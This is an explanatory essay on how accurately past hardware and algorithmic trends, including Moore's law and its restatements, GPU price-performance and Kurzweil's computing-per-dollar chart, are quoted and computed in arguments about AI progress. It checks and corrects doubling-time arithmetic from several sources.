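# The accuracy of claims about past hardware and software trends in arguments about AI progress

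## What a trend claim measures and why forecasts of AI depend on it

Much of the evidence in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the history of computing. The price of computation has fallen enormously since the 1940s, and over the past decade or so researchers have learned to train AI systems to a given standard with far less calculation. People who argue that AI will keep advancing quickly, or will speed up, usually estimate the rate of one of these trends and extrapolate it. The most famous rate comes from Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip, though people routinely cite it for speed or price. The many other estimates disagree with one another, sometimes because they measure different things and sometimes because someone miscopied a figure or chose a favorable range of years.

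Forecasts and policy proposals use these rates directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask how a slowdown in the growth of computing before 2030 would affect forecasts of what AI agents can do, and their model relies on that growth having been steady from 2019 to 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of computing, or start with a large amount, because the computing a dollar of hardware buys grows about 1.3 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year. Together those rates cut the cost of training a given system to about a fifteenth in two years. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2 times a year instead, the cost would fall only to about a seventh.

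### The five parts of a claim

A checkable trend claim has five parts: the quantity, the unit, the machines or models counted, the period, and the rate fitted to the data. "Computing gets twice as good every two years" is too vague to check. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, supplies all five parts for the chips on which companies run AI. It measures the performance that a dollar of chip spending buys, in bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar, across 24 chips weighted by how much buyers spent on each. The fitted growth rate from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

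Changing any one part of a trend claim can change the rate. In an earlier study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most used to train AI) released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best performance per dollar each month. Only the set of chips differed, while the quantity, unit and span of years stayed the same. The faster rate for research GPUs may partly reflect laboratories choosing better chips over time rather than improvements in the hardware itself.

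The measured rate of improvement also depends on the unit. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review of older estimates, put the long-run improvement since the 1940s at about tenfold every five years when measured in instructions per second per dollar, but tenfold every 7.7 years for arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part.

### Converting one rate into another

Authors express the same growth as a doubling time, a yearly factor, a percentage, a fall in price or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If T is the doubling time in years and g the factor by which the quantity grows in a year, then

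g = 2^(1/T)  and  T = ln 2 / ln g.

Over n years the quantity grows by 2^(n/T). For a price that falls by a fraction d each year, the halving time is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − d),

and what a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d). Orders of magnitude per year are the base-10 logarithm of g.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Equivalent yearly price fall | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over ten years |
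|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 50% | 3.3 years | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 37% | 5.0 years | 102 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 29% | 6.6 years | 32 times |
| 30 months | 1.32 | 24% | 8.3 years | 16 times |
| 36 months | 1.26 | 21% | 10.0 years | 10 times |

Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 100 times, compared with 32 times if it doubles every 24 months. Price declines lead to a different mistake. A price that falls 30% a year halves in 1.9 years, not 50/30 = 1.7 years, because each year's 30% comes off a smaller price. A dollar also buys 43% more each year, not 30% more.

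When a source gives both a total and a rate, the conversion is worth redoing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports a 44-fold gain over seven years and a doubling time of 16 months. The formula gives 15.4 months, which is close enough. But a table in the same paper lists the period as six years, which would give a doubling time of about 13 months.

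### Operations, number formats and prices

The basic unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations done per second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4. One NVIDIA H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 16,000 years to do that many operations at its full 16-bit speed.

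A number format, or precision, sets how many bits represent each number, and a chip does more operations per second with fewer bits. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the H100 runs about 15 times faster in a 16-bit format (FP16) than in the older 32-bit standard (FP32), and about 30 times faster with 8-bit integers. Part of that speedup comes from circuits built specially for the shorter formats. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips at a fixed format has doubled only every 2.3 years. Comparing an old chip's FP32 speed with the H100's FP16 speed therefore includes a one-off jump equal to about nine years of growth at a fixed format.

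A single chip can have two published peak speeds for the same number format. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, marked with an asterisk, while Epoch AI gives about 990 trillion for ordinary dense matrix multiplication. Training typically achieves between 20% and 70% of peak speed.

Epoch AI's newer chip series measures performance in bit-operations to try to get around the problem that a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores the same at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second as at 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. The series therefore leaves out whatever developers gain simply by using fewer bits.

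Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. A price-performance figure means little unless its author states the number format and the kind of price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) specifies FP32 and 2024 dollars. The price can be, for example, a list price, the price buyers paid, a production cost or an hourly rent. Epoch AI's chip series uses sale prices for NVIDIA, which include NVIDIA's profit, but procurement costs for Google, which until recently did not sell its chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes Google's price-performance look better by comparison.

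Speed per dollar is still not operations per dollar, the thing a developer with a budget cares about. That takes an assumption about how long the chip stays in use:

operations per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × seconds of use × share of peak achieved) / price.

An H100 bought for 26,000 dollars and used for two years at 40% of its peak FP16 speed performs about 10^18 operations per dollar, excluding the costs of electricity, networking and buildings. Using it for four years instead doubles that figure with no change in the chip.

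### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown counted the training operations that later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. That number is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an old one, called the reference algorithm. A gain is meaningful only if the reference algorithm is specified. Many estimates of algorithmic progress also include gains from better training data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that data may account for most of the measured progress, and that "software progress" is therefore a better term.

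Multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method gives effective compute, the amount that a developer would have needed with the older method to get the same result. Training compute is itself spending times operations per dollar, which produces the identity on which many arguments about AI rest:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain.

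Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this product in 2023. The model projects each factor forward and treats transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, as achievable once the product exceeds an estimated requirement. Hernandez and Brown had earlier calculated the product for past progress, multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold algorithmic gain to get 7.5 million. They called this figure more speculative than the rest of their paper.

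Because the factors multiply, so do their yearly growth rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of 3.5 times a year for training costs and 1.49 times a year for chip performance per dollar. The product is 5.2, very near the 5 times a year given on the same page for training compute. The match is reassuring but looser than it looks, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and is measured in FLOP, while the chip trend starts in 2023 and is measured in bit-operations.

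The identity holds only if an algorithmic gain is the same size at every scale. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the relation more generally, as a chain in which hardware turns dollars into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance. The chain reduces to a simple product only under that condition. Some gains are scale-dependent, meaning their size changes with training compute. The newsletter essay cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. With gains like that, a halt in compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treats the factors as independent would miss that slowdown.

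### Borrowing a rate from the wrong factor

Using one factor's growth rate for another can produce large errors. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, but most of that growth has come from developers spending more. The computing that a fixed budget can buy grows only as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, or about 7 over five years. Applying the training compute rate to that budget would give a factor of 3,125 instead. The opposite mistake is to assume that AI's total inputs grow only as fast as chips improve, which underestimates growth because it leaves out both increased spending and better algorithms.

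Hernandez and Brown also borrowed a rate, which they acknowledged. They used Moore's law as the hardware rate to divide the 300,000-fold rise between better hardware and greater spending (with more chips working in parallel). A doubling every two years gives hardware a factor of 8 over six years and leaves a factor of 37,500 for spending and parallel chips. Epoch AI later measured a 2.46-year doubling time for GPU price-performance, which would give hardware a factor of 5.4 and leave about 55,000. The total is unchanged, but the split matters a good deal to a forecaster who thinks budgets will reach a limit.

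Falling dollar costs can be mistaken for algorithmic progress in the same way. Hernandez and Brown found a 10-fold fall in the operations needed to match ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, while entrants in a public contest called DawnBench cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of 184. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of the hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also attributes only part of the fall in the price of using AI models to algorithms. It estimates that part at about 3-fold a year and attributes the rest to cheaper hardware and stiffer competition among sellers.

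### Four kinds of fault

Most errors in claims about past trends are of four kinds, and each kind can make progress look too fast or too slow.

A figure is misquoted if it differs from what its source gives, or if no one can find a source for it. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to substantiate a 2015 price for computing on Wikipedia and failed. The price was less than a tenth of any they could find on sale, so it made progress look too fast. Outdated figures often make progress look too slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a rate of 1.3 times a year for hardware, which came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newer chip series gives 1.49, so repeating the old number as Epoch AI's current one understates the trend.

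A claim uses the wrong quantity when its figure is accurate but doesn't measure what the argument needs. Moore's law is the most common example. In a study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI compared it with price-performance by assuming that speed doubles along with transistor density, and acknowledged that the two are not quite comparable. Moore's law somewhat overstates how fast price-performance improved for those GPUs. Trends in FP32 price-performance can understate progress, because they miss the gains that chip designers made in the shorter number formats that AI developers now use.

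Selective period or data means choosing, knowingly or not, the years or machines that suit the conclusion. Epoch AI's chip series grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, a doubling time of nearly 12 years, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Real data could therefore support either a pessimist who ended the series in mid-2024 or an optimist who started it then. The choice of chip also affects the result. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, but a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12.

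A trend claim has false precision when it states a rate more exactly than the evidence allows. The worst cases are claims about algorithms. The error bars on the estimates collected in the newsletter essay range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author declines to defend "3× per year" or any other single number. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over three years, that guess compounds to a factor of 1,000, while the ends of the interval compound to 8 and 125,000.

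## What Moore's law said and how it was restated

In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore to forecast the next ten years of the chip industry. Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the few companies then making integrated circuits, which put many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), is the source of Moore's law. The article is about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest to manufacture. Moore gave no rate for computing speed, and his only figure on price was a forecast of manufacturing cost.

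### Moore's own versions

As a manufacturer adds components to a chip, the cost per component falls at first, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however many components the chip has. Beyond some number, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises. In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

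Moore's figures don't quite agree. Ten yearly doublings from 50 components give 51,200. Reaching 65,000 requires starting from about 64, which was the size of a chip Fairchild was about to release, according to Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015). Mack adds that Moore drew his line through only five points. Moore also expected the cheapest chips of 1970 to have about 1,000 components, which means a doubling every 14 months rather than every 12. He expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months. Moore didn't state that 18-month figure himself, and its match with the "18 months" of later versions seems to be a coincidence.

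By 1975 Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded, and he reviewed the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He reported that complexity had about doubled every year, but he was now counting components on the most complex chips instead of the cheapest. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown 20 times in area, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", much of which meant wasting less space between components. He thought cleverness could give at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This is roughly consistent with his figures, since a factor of 640 in 16 years, from larger chips and finer lines alone, is a doubling every 21 months.

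The 1975 paper is also the usual evidence that the 1965 forecast came true. Ilkka Tuomi, a technology researcher, disputed this in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). The data point for 1975 was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, then explained the growth as if it had about 64,000. The choice of figure barely affects the rate. Growth from the single transistor of 1959 to 64,000 components means a doubling every 12 months, compared with 12.8 months for 32,000 and 13.7 for 16,384. Tuomi's more serious objection was that Moore had forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and this chip probably wasn't the cheapest by that measure, since Intel dropped it after a few months.

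Moore narrowed the claim again in 1979. As Tuomi recounts, he labeled the curve "Moore's Law limit" and presented it as the most that the technology could achieve. Most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Moore attributed the shortfall to design, because engineers struggled to define products that could use so many components. The industry had got around this problem by making calculators and memory chips, which were simple to design and sold in large numbers. The limit could therefore double every two years without the number of components on a typical chip doing the same.

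### Where the 18 months came from

Moore denied giving the 18-month doubling time that most people attribute to him. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," he told an interviewer whom Tuomi quotes. In recollections included in *Moore on Moore*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, he credited the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House started from a two-year doubling of complexity, accounted for transistors also getting faster, and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months.

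House's sum needs very little extra speed. If performance is the number of transistors multiplied by their speed, the rates of doubling per month add up:

1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72.

Speed therefore has to double only every 72 months, or grow 3.2-fold in a decade. Tuomi doubts that the 18-month figure could have come from such a calculation, because people already used it in the 1980s, when clock speed (the rate of the ticks that time a processor's operations) was rising slowly. But in the data he cites, clock speed rose about fourfold in the first decade of personal computers, which is more than House needed. Combined with a doubling of transistors every two years, that growth doubles performance every 17 months.

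The calculation rests on a weak assumption, that performance equals transistor count times clock speed. On that assumption, doubling the transistor count every two years and quadrupling the clock speed would raise performance 128-fold over a decade. Tuomi found that Intel's ratings of its own processors, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), rose only about tenfold in their first ten years, doubling about every three years.

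Other measurements are closer to House's figure. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) cites work by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, who found that the capacity of computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog essay on the physical limits of chips, gives growth of 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. It equates this with a doubling every two years, but the correct figure is 21 months. Tuomi's rate is probably too slow for the best machines, since he also counted cheap and low-power models, and MIPS ratings miss any gain from making each instruction do more work. Eighteen months is a defensible doubling time for computer performance before the mid-2000s, but it is wrong as a quotation from Moore and as a rate for the transistors on processors.

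The 18-month figure does fit memory chips. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published Muehlhauser and Rieber's review *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. It includes a textbook's account of DRAM, the main memory of computers, in which chipmakers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades, which is a doubling every 18 months. Mack likewise gives about 18 months for memory and two years for processors, and attributes the difference to memory's simpler design. The two rates have sometimes been confused. In 2000 an article in *Physics Today* defined Moore's law as a fourfold increase every three years in the caption to a chart whose data doubled every 26 months, as a reader worked out the following year.

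### From components to prices

The quantity that was supposed to double changed along with the rate. Tuomi found that Bill Gates applied the 18-month period to processing power on a chip, Al Gore to computing power in general, and the economist Robert Gordon to the falling price of computing power. Each claim could be true regardless of what Moore wrote, but each needs evidence beyond transistor counts.

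Converting transistor counts into processing power requires an assumption about what the transistors do. Intel's 8088, the processor in early personal computers, needed 12 clock ticks on average to carry out an instruction, while processors in 2002 could carry out three or more per tick. That is at least a 36-fold gain from design, on top of any change in clock speed. Computing power in general also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, which were then around ten times slower than the connections inside a chip. Prices also depend on competition and on how well supply matches demand. In the 1985 slump, for example, chip prices collapsed because manufacturers had built far more capacity than customers wanted.

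Official sources repeated the errors. In April 2002 Intel's website attributed the 18-month doubling to Moore's 1965 paper, and Intel later removed the specific doubling times. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's joint forecast, defined Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months but used a three-year doubling, half that rate, in its near-term processor forecasts. In another popular version, from the technology writer Robert Cringely, the number of transistors per square inch doubles every 18 months, which leaves out the growth in chip area that Moore had counted.

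Even eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, which reported an interview Moore gave at an Intel conference in 2007, defined his law as processing power doubling every 18 months. Intel now uses two years, but its *Press Kit* on the subject adds the condition "with minimal rise in cost". Some speakers on AI still cite 18 months.

### Tuomi's test on Intel processors

Tuomi checked the popular versions against figures that Intel had published alongside its description of Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. The table shows how many transistors a chip would have had after 29 years of growth from 2,250 at each doubling time.

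| Doubling time | Doublings in 29 years | Predicted transistors in 2000 | Predicted count divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 29 | 1.2 trillion | 29,000 |
| 18 months | 19.3 | 1.49 billion | 35 |
| 24 months | 14.5 | 52 million | 1.24 |

Tuomi correctly calculated that the 18-month rule overestimates the Pentium 4's transistor count by about 1.4 billion, and the two-year rule by about 10 million. He used these results to help argue that Moore's law "never was valid", but they show only that the 18-month rule fails badly. The two-year rule, which is the one Moore gave in 1975, comes within 24% of the actual count after growth of nearly 19,000-fold. A doubling time of 24.5 months would have matched it exactly.

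Growth between those endpoints was much less regular. Tuomi fitted trends to all of Intel's processors up to the early Pentium III and Celeron models and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The two-year rule predicts 18.4 million transistors for 1997, about two and a half times as many as the Pentium II had, though the Pentium 4 made up most of the gap three years later.

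It did so largely with cache, fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Transistors are packed more tightly in memory than in processing circuits, so moving memory onto the chip raised the count quickly. In 1998 Intel sold a 300 MHz Celeron with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a new version called the 300A with 19 million. The additional transistors were cache, so someone using the transistor count to measure processing circuits would have wrongly inferred a large increase.

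Chart-makers also have a lot of freedom in choosing dates. The first 16-kilobit DRAM chips went on sale in 1976, but they might belong at 1983 if chips are dated by when they were cheapest to produce, which Tuomi infers from shipments. Most charts of Moore's law don't indicate which kind of date they use.

### Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi's critique drew a reply in 2003 from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose forecasts rely heavily on exponential growth in computing and whose chart of computing per dollar covers a century. Kurzweil conceded that people misquote Moore when they attribute the 18-month figure to him. But he defended exponential growth, objected that Tuomi had included weaker chips in his trends, and found an arithmetical error in the critique.

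Kurzweil's objection about weaker chips is sound for the 1975 and 1979 versions, which concern the most complex chips a manufacturer can make. A cut-down processor released years after the flagship lowers the fitted growth rate, but it is not evidence that growth in the most complex chips has slowed. In Tuomi's own examples, transistor counts rose from 275,000 in the 80386 chips of 1988 to 1.4 million in the 80486 SL of late 1992, doubling every 20 to 26 months depending on the starting month in 1988. His fitted trend for the period has a doubling time of 33 months. The objection has less force against claims about what ordinary buyers got, because they bought the weaker chips as well.

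Kurzweil and Tuomi largely meant different things by exponential growth. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant rate, while Kurzweil used it very loosely. Kurzweil mocked the idea that information technology was "flat" by comparing a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000. If "several million" means 3 million, that is a six-million-fold improvement in 36 years, or a doubling about every 19 months before adjusting for inflation. Tuomi had never denied growth on that scale or called it linear. Kurzweil's comparison gives an average rate over the 36 years but doesn't show that the rate was constant. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend for another ten years needs a nearly constant rate, and Tuomi's evidence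 against one still holds, even if his doubling times are too long for the best chips.

Kurzweil was plainly right about the arithmetic. Tuomi had converted a yearly price fall of 32% into a halving time of 30 months. The correct figure is

12 × ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.32) = 21.6 months.

Putting ln(1 + 0.32) in the denominator gives Tuomi's 30 months, but this treats a 32% fall as 32% growth. He makes the same mistake throughout the price section of his 2002 paper, where he compares falls in the quality-adjusted price of personal computers with the 18-month rule. Most of the rates he used came from a study by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, and one came from the economist Ariel Pakes.

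| Estimate | Yearly price fall | Halving time in Tuomi's paper | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction changes Tuomi's conclusion that prices had never halved every 18 months. He was right by a wide margin for 1976 to 1989, and the older studies he collected, with yearly falls of 20% to 30%, still give halving times of 37 to 23 months. But Berndt's estimates show prices halving faster than every 18 months in the late 1990s. Pakes's estimate for nearly the same years is almost three times slower, so the 18-month price claim is unproven for that period rather than false.

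### When clock speed left the trend

Until the early 2000s a loose reading of Moore's law did little harm, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, had described why. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by k, the square of its voltage falls by k², and it can switch k times as often. Its power therefore falls by k². Its area also falls by k², so the chip can hold more transistors and run faster while producing the same heat per square millimeter.

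This rule, called Dennard scaling, failed when transistors shrank below about 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that at that size, electrons leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off, and engineers had to stop cutting the voltage sharply to keep control of the transistors. Without lower voltage, the power per transistor in the formula no longer falls if frequency keeps rising, so doubling the number of transistors per square millimeter doubles the heat. Even at an unchanged clock speed, that doubling raises the heat per square millimeter by 41%. Muehlhauser and Rieber mention a further consequence, "dark silicon", the parts of a chip that have to stay switched off to keep it cool.

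Clock speed stopped following its exponential trend in 2004, but a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, showed it rising steeply to 2016. The chart's figures from 2001 on were projections from the 2002 industry roadmap, and Muehlhauser and Rieber note that the actual increase fell far short of them. The roadmap was a reasonable source at the time, but the chart showed readers its forecast and the earlier measurements as one line. The Chip Letter reports that the roadmap's 2023 successor puts the maximum clock speed at 5 to 6 GHz because of heat.

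The number of transistors per chip kept rising. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, because a single core could no longer speed up at the old rate. Several cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. According to Soft Machines, growth in raw computing power slowed substantially over the two decades that followed, though better software and specialized chips such as GPUs made up for some of the slowdown. A forecaster using Moore's law after 2004 would therefore have done well at predicting transistor counts but been badly wrong about the speed of a single processor.

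Improvement in energy efficiency slowed too. Koomey's law is the observation that computations per unit of energy double at a regular rate, and Our World in Data gives a doubling time of 1.5 years over 60 years. (Our World in Data writes that efficiency "has halved", evidently meaning the energy needed.) At that rate, a unit of energy would support about a trillion times more computation after 60 years. Koomey himself later found that the doubling time had lengthened. Projections of data center electricity demand based on the 1.5-year figure will therefore be too low, all else being equal.

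Memory slowed on a different schedule. DRAM makers quadrupled capacity every three years, then doubled it every two years after 1998, and doubled it only once between 2006 and 2010. SRAM, the faster memory used for cache, became cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly afterward. Hard-disk prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011 and pushed prices up. Prices were then comparatively flat until Muehlhauser and Rieber's 2014 review. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially at that date, so information technology had no single trend.

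### Whether Moore's law is dead

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, declared Moore's law dead. That same month Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". But in remarks that The Chip Letter transcribed around the end of 2023, Gelsinger estimated that the doubling time was closer to three years than two.

People have announced the end of Moore's law for almost as long as it has existed. *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) describes how breakthroughs repeatedly overcame presumed physical limits. Mark Bohr of Intel joked that the end was always ten years away. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that progress is about to stop. It is weaker evidence that the doubling time will stay at two years, because the industry could overcome every barrier but take longer each time.

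Measuring the slowdown requires care because the names of manufacturing processes are misleading. A "5 nm" process contains no transistor of that size. The industry roadmap gave such chips a spacing of 48 nanometers between transistor gates and 36 nanometers between the wires that connect them. Multiplying the two gives the smallest area a transistor can occupy, 1,728 square nanometers, which equals a square about 42 nanometers on a side. If the names were real lengths, moving from "5 nm" to "2 nm" would fit 6.25 times as many transistors into the same space.

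Soft Machines tracks that minimum area for each process since 1994. Density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and then slightly more slowly until 2009. In 2012 manufacturers began to build transistors as upright fins, which kept the trend going for roughly another decade. The "2 nm" process introduced by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2025 confirmed that density was leveling off markedly. The density of SRAM, the memory used for cache, has stalled even more. TSMC and Intel claim about 38 million bits per square millimeter for their newest processes, just under 20% more than the previous best. At 20% per generation, SRAM density would take nearly four generations to double.

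The best-known case that the law still holds rests on transistor counts. Our World in Data charts them from 1970 and concludes that they have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, "just as Moore predicted". That is a fair description of the counts, but the forecast it quotes, from 1965, was for a doubling every year. The article also describes the number of transistors on a chip as transistor density. A manufacturer can raise the count without raising density by making a bigger chip, so counts can stay on trend for some time after density has fallen behind. Intel's 8080 measured 20 square millimeters and Apple's M1 Max measures 425, so part of the long rise in counts came from area.

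Cost is the hardest part of the claim to verify, and it was the core of the 1965 paper. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade the cost of finished silicon had risen about 10% a year per unit of area, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. The cost per transistor was therefore multiplied each year by

1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825,

which is a halving every 3.6 years. So even before the recent slowdown, transistors were getting cheaper at about half the pace that a two-year rule would suggest. Mack thought 2015 might turn out to be the year when the cost stopped falling. It is unclear whether it did. The equipment has certainly become more expensive, and Intel reportedly paid 275 million dollars for a single new lithography machine at the end of 2023. If density now doubles every three years, the cost of silicon per unit of area can rise by up to 26% a year before transistors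 start to get more expensive. A chart of transistor counts can't tell anyone whether that has happened.

Huang is right if Moore's law means a doubling of density every two years, but wrong if it means that chips keep gaining transistors. The law's defenders have good evidence for transistor counts up to about 2020 and weaker evidence since. They have not shown that Intel's condition of a "minimal rise in cost" still holds. The roadmap projects that designers will roughly double density around 2031 by stacking one transistor on top of another. After that, it projects more layers but no further shrinking.

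Moore himself was wary of long extrapolations. In the 1970s he extrapolated the growth in the diameter of silicon wafers, the disks from which manufacturers cut chips, and got 57 inches. Wafers reached about 12 inches, and even that surprised him. "I never believed wafers were going to get that big," he said, according to Fortune's *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007).

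The slowdown in transistor progress has so far mattered less for AI than either side of this dispute might suggest. In 2023 Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said that the speed at which a single NVIDIA chip could run AI models had risen more than 1,000-fold in ten years. He credited better manufacturing processes with a factor of only 2.5, according to The Chip Letter.

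## The hundred-year chart of computing per dollar

Ray Kurzweil's best-known chart traces computing per dollar back to around 1900, decades before the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes. It runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to modern chips. Each point is one machine, plotted by its year and by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a quantity with a constant doubling time would follow a straight line. Kurzweil's points bend upward, and he concluded that the growth rate was itself growing.

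The investor Steve Jurvetson has extended the chart by adding new machines. The version in *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) covers 128 years, and by Jurvetson's account it drew 11 million views on X.

### The double-exponential claim

Kurzweil set out the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by the time of writing. Growth is "double exponential" if its rate also grows exponentially. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines amounts to

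log10 S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. It puts S at about 10^16, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, in 2023. The doubling time on this curve is

4.1 years / 3.4^((year − 1900)/100),

or 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.1 in 2005. It falls to three years only around 1925, so the "three years" of the popular version is too fast for 1900 even on Kurzweil's own curve.

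He also offered a reason for the shape. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If speed per dollar is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to speed per dollar, then dW/dt = kW and growth is an ordinary exponential. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, at a rate c, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k e^(ct) W,  with the solution  W = A exp((k/c) e^(ct)),

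which is a double exponential. In this model the trend speeds up at exactly the rate at which resources grow. Kurzweil's fitted curve speeds up 3.4-fold in a century, which requires resources to grow by only 1.2% a year. They grew far faster than that. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that manufacturers built 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, which is growth of about 27% a year. The model can produce a curve of the right general shape, but it doesn't explain the one Kurzweil fitted.

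Jurvetson's descriptions of the chart are inconsistent. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) he wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every year for the past 30 years, and in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) he wrote the same of the past 35 years. Both times he called the curve a double exponential, but doubling every year for 35 years is plain exponential growth. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time should have fallen from 1.4 years to 0.9 between 1988 and 2023.

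### Putting unlike machines on one scale

One of the early machines on the chart is Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which was used to count the 1890 United States census. It read punched cards, about one every two seconds in a government test, and advanced a counter for each category. It couldn't subtract, multiply or divide, so anyone who gives it a speed in calculations per second has to decide how many of a later computer's arithmetic operations are equivalent to processing one card.

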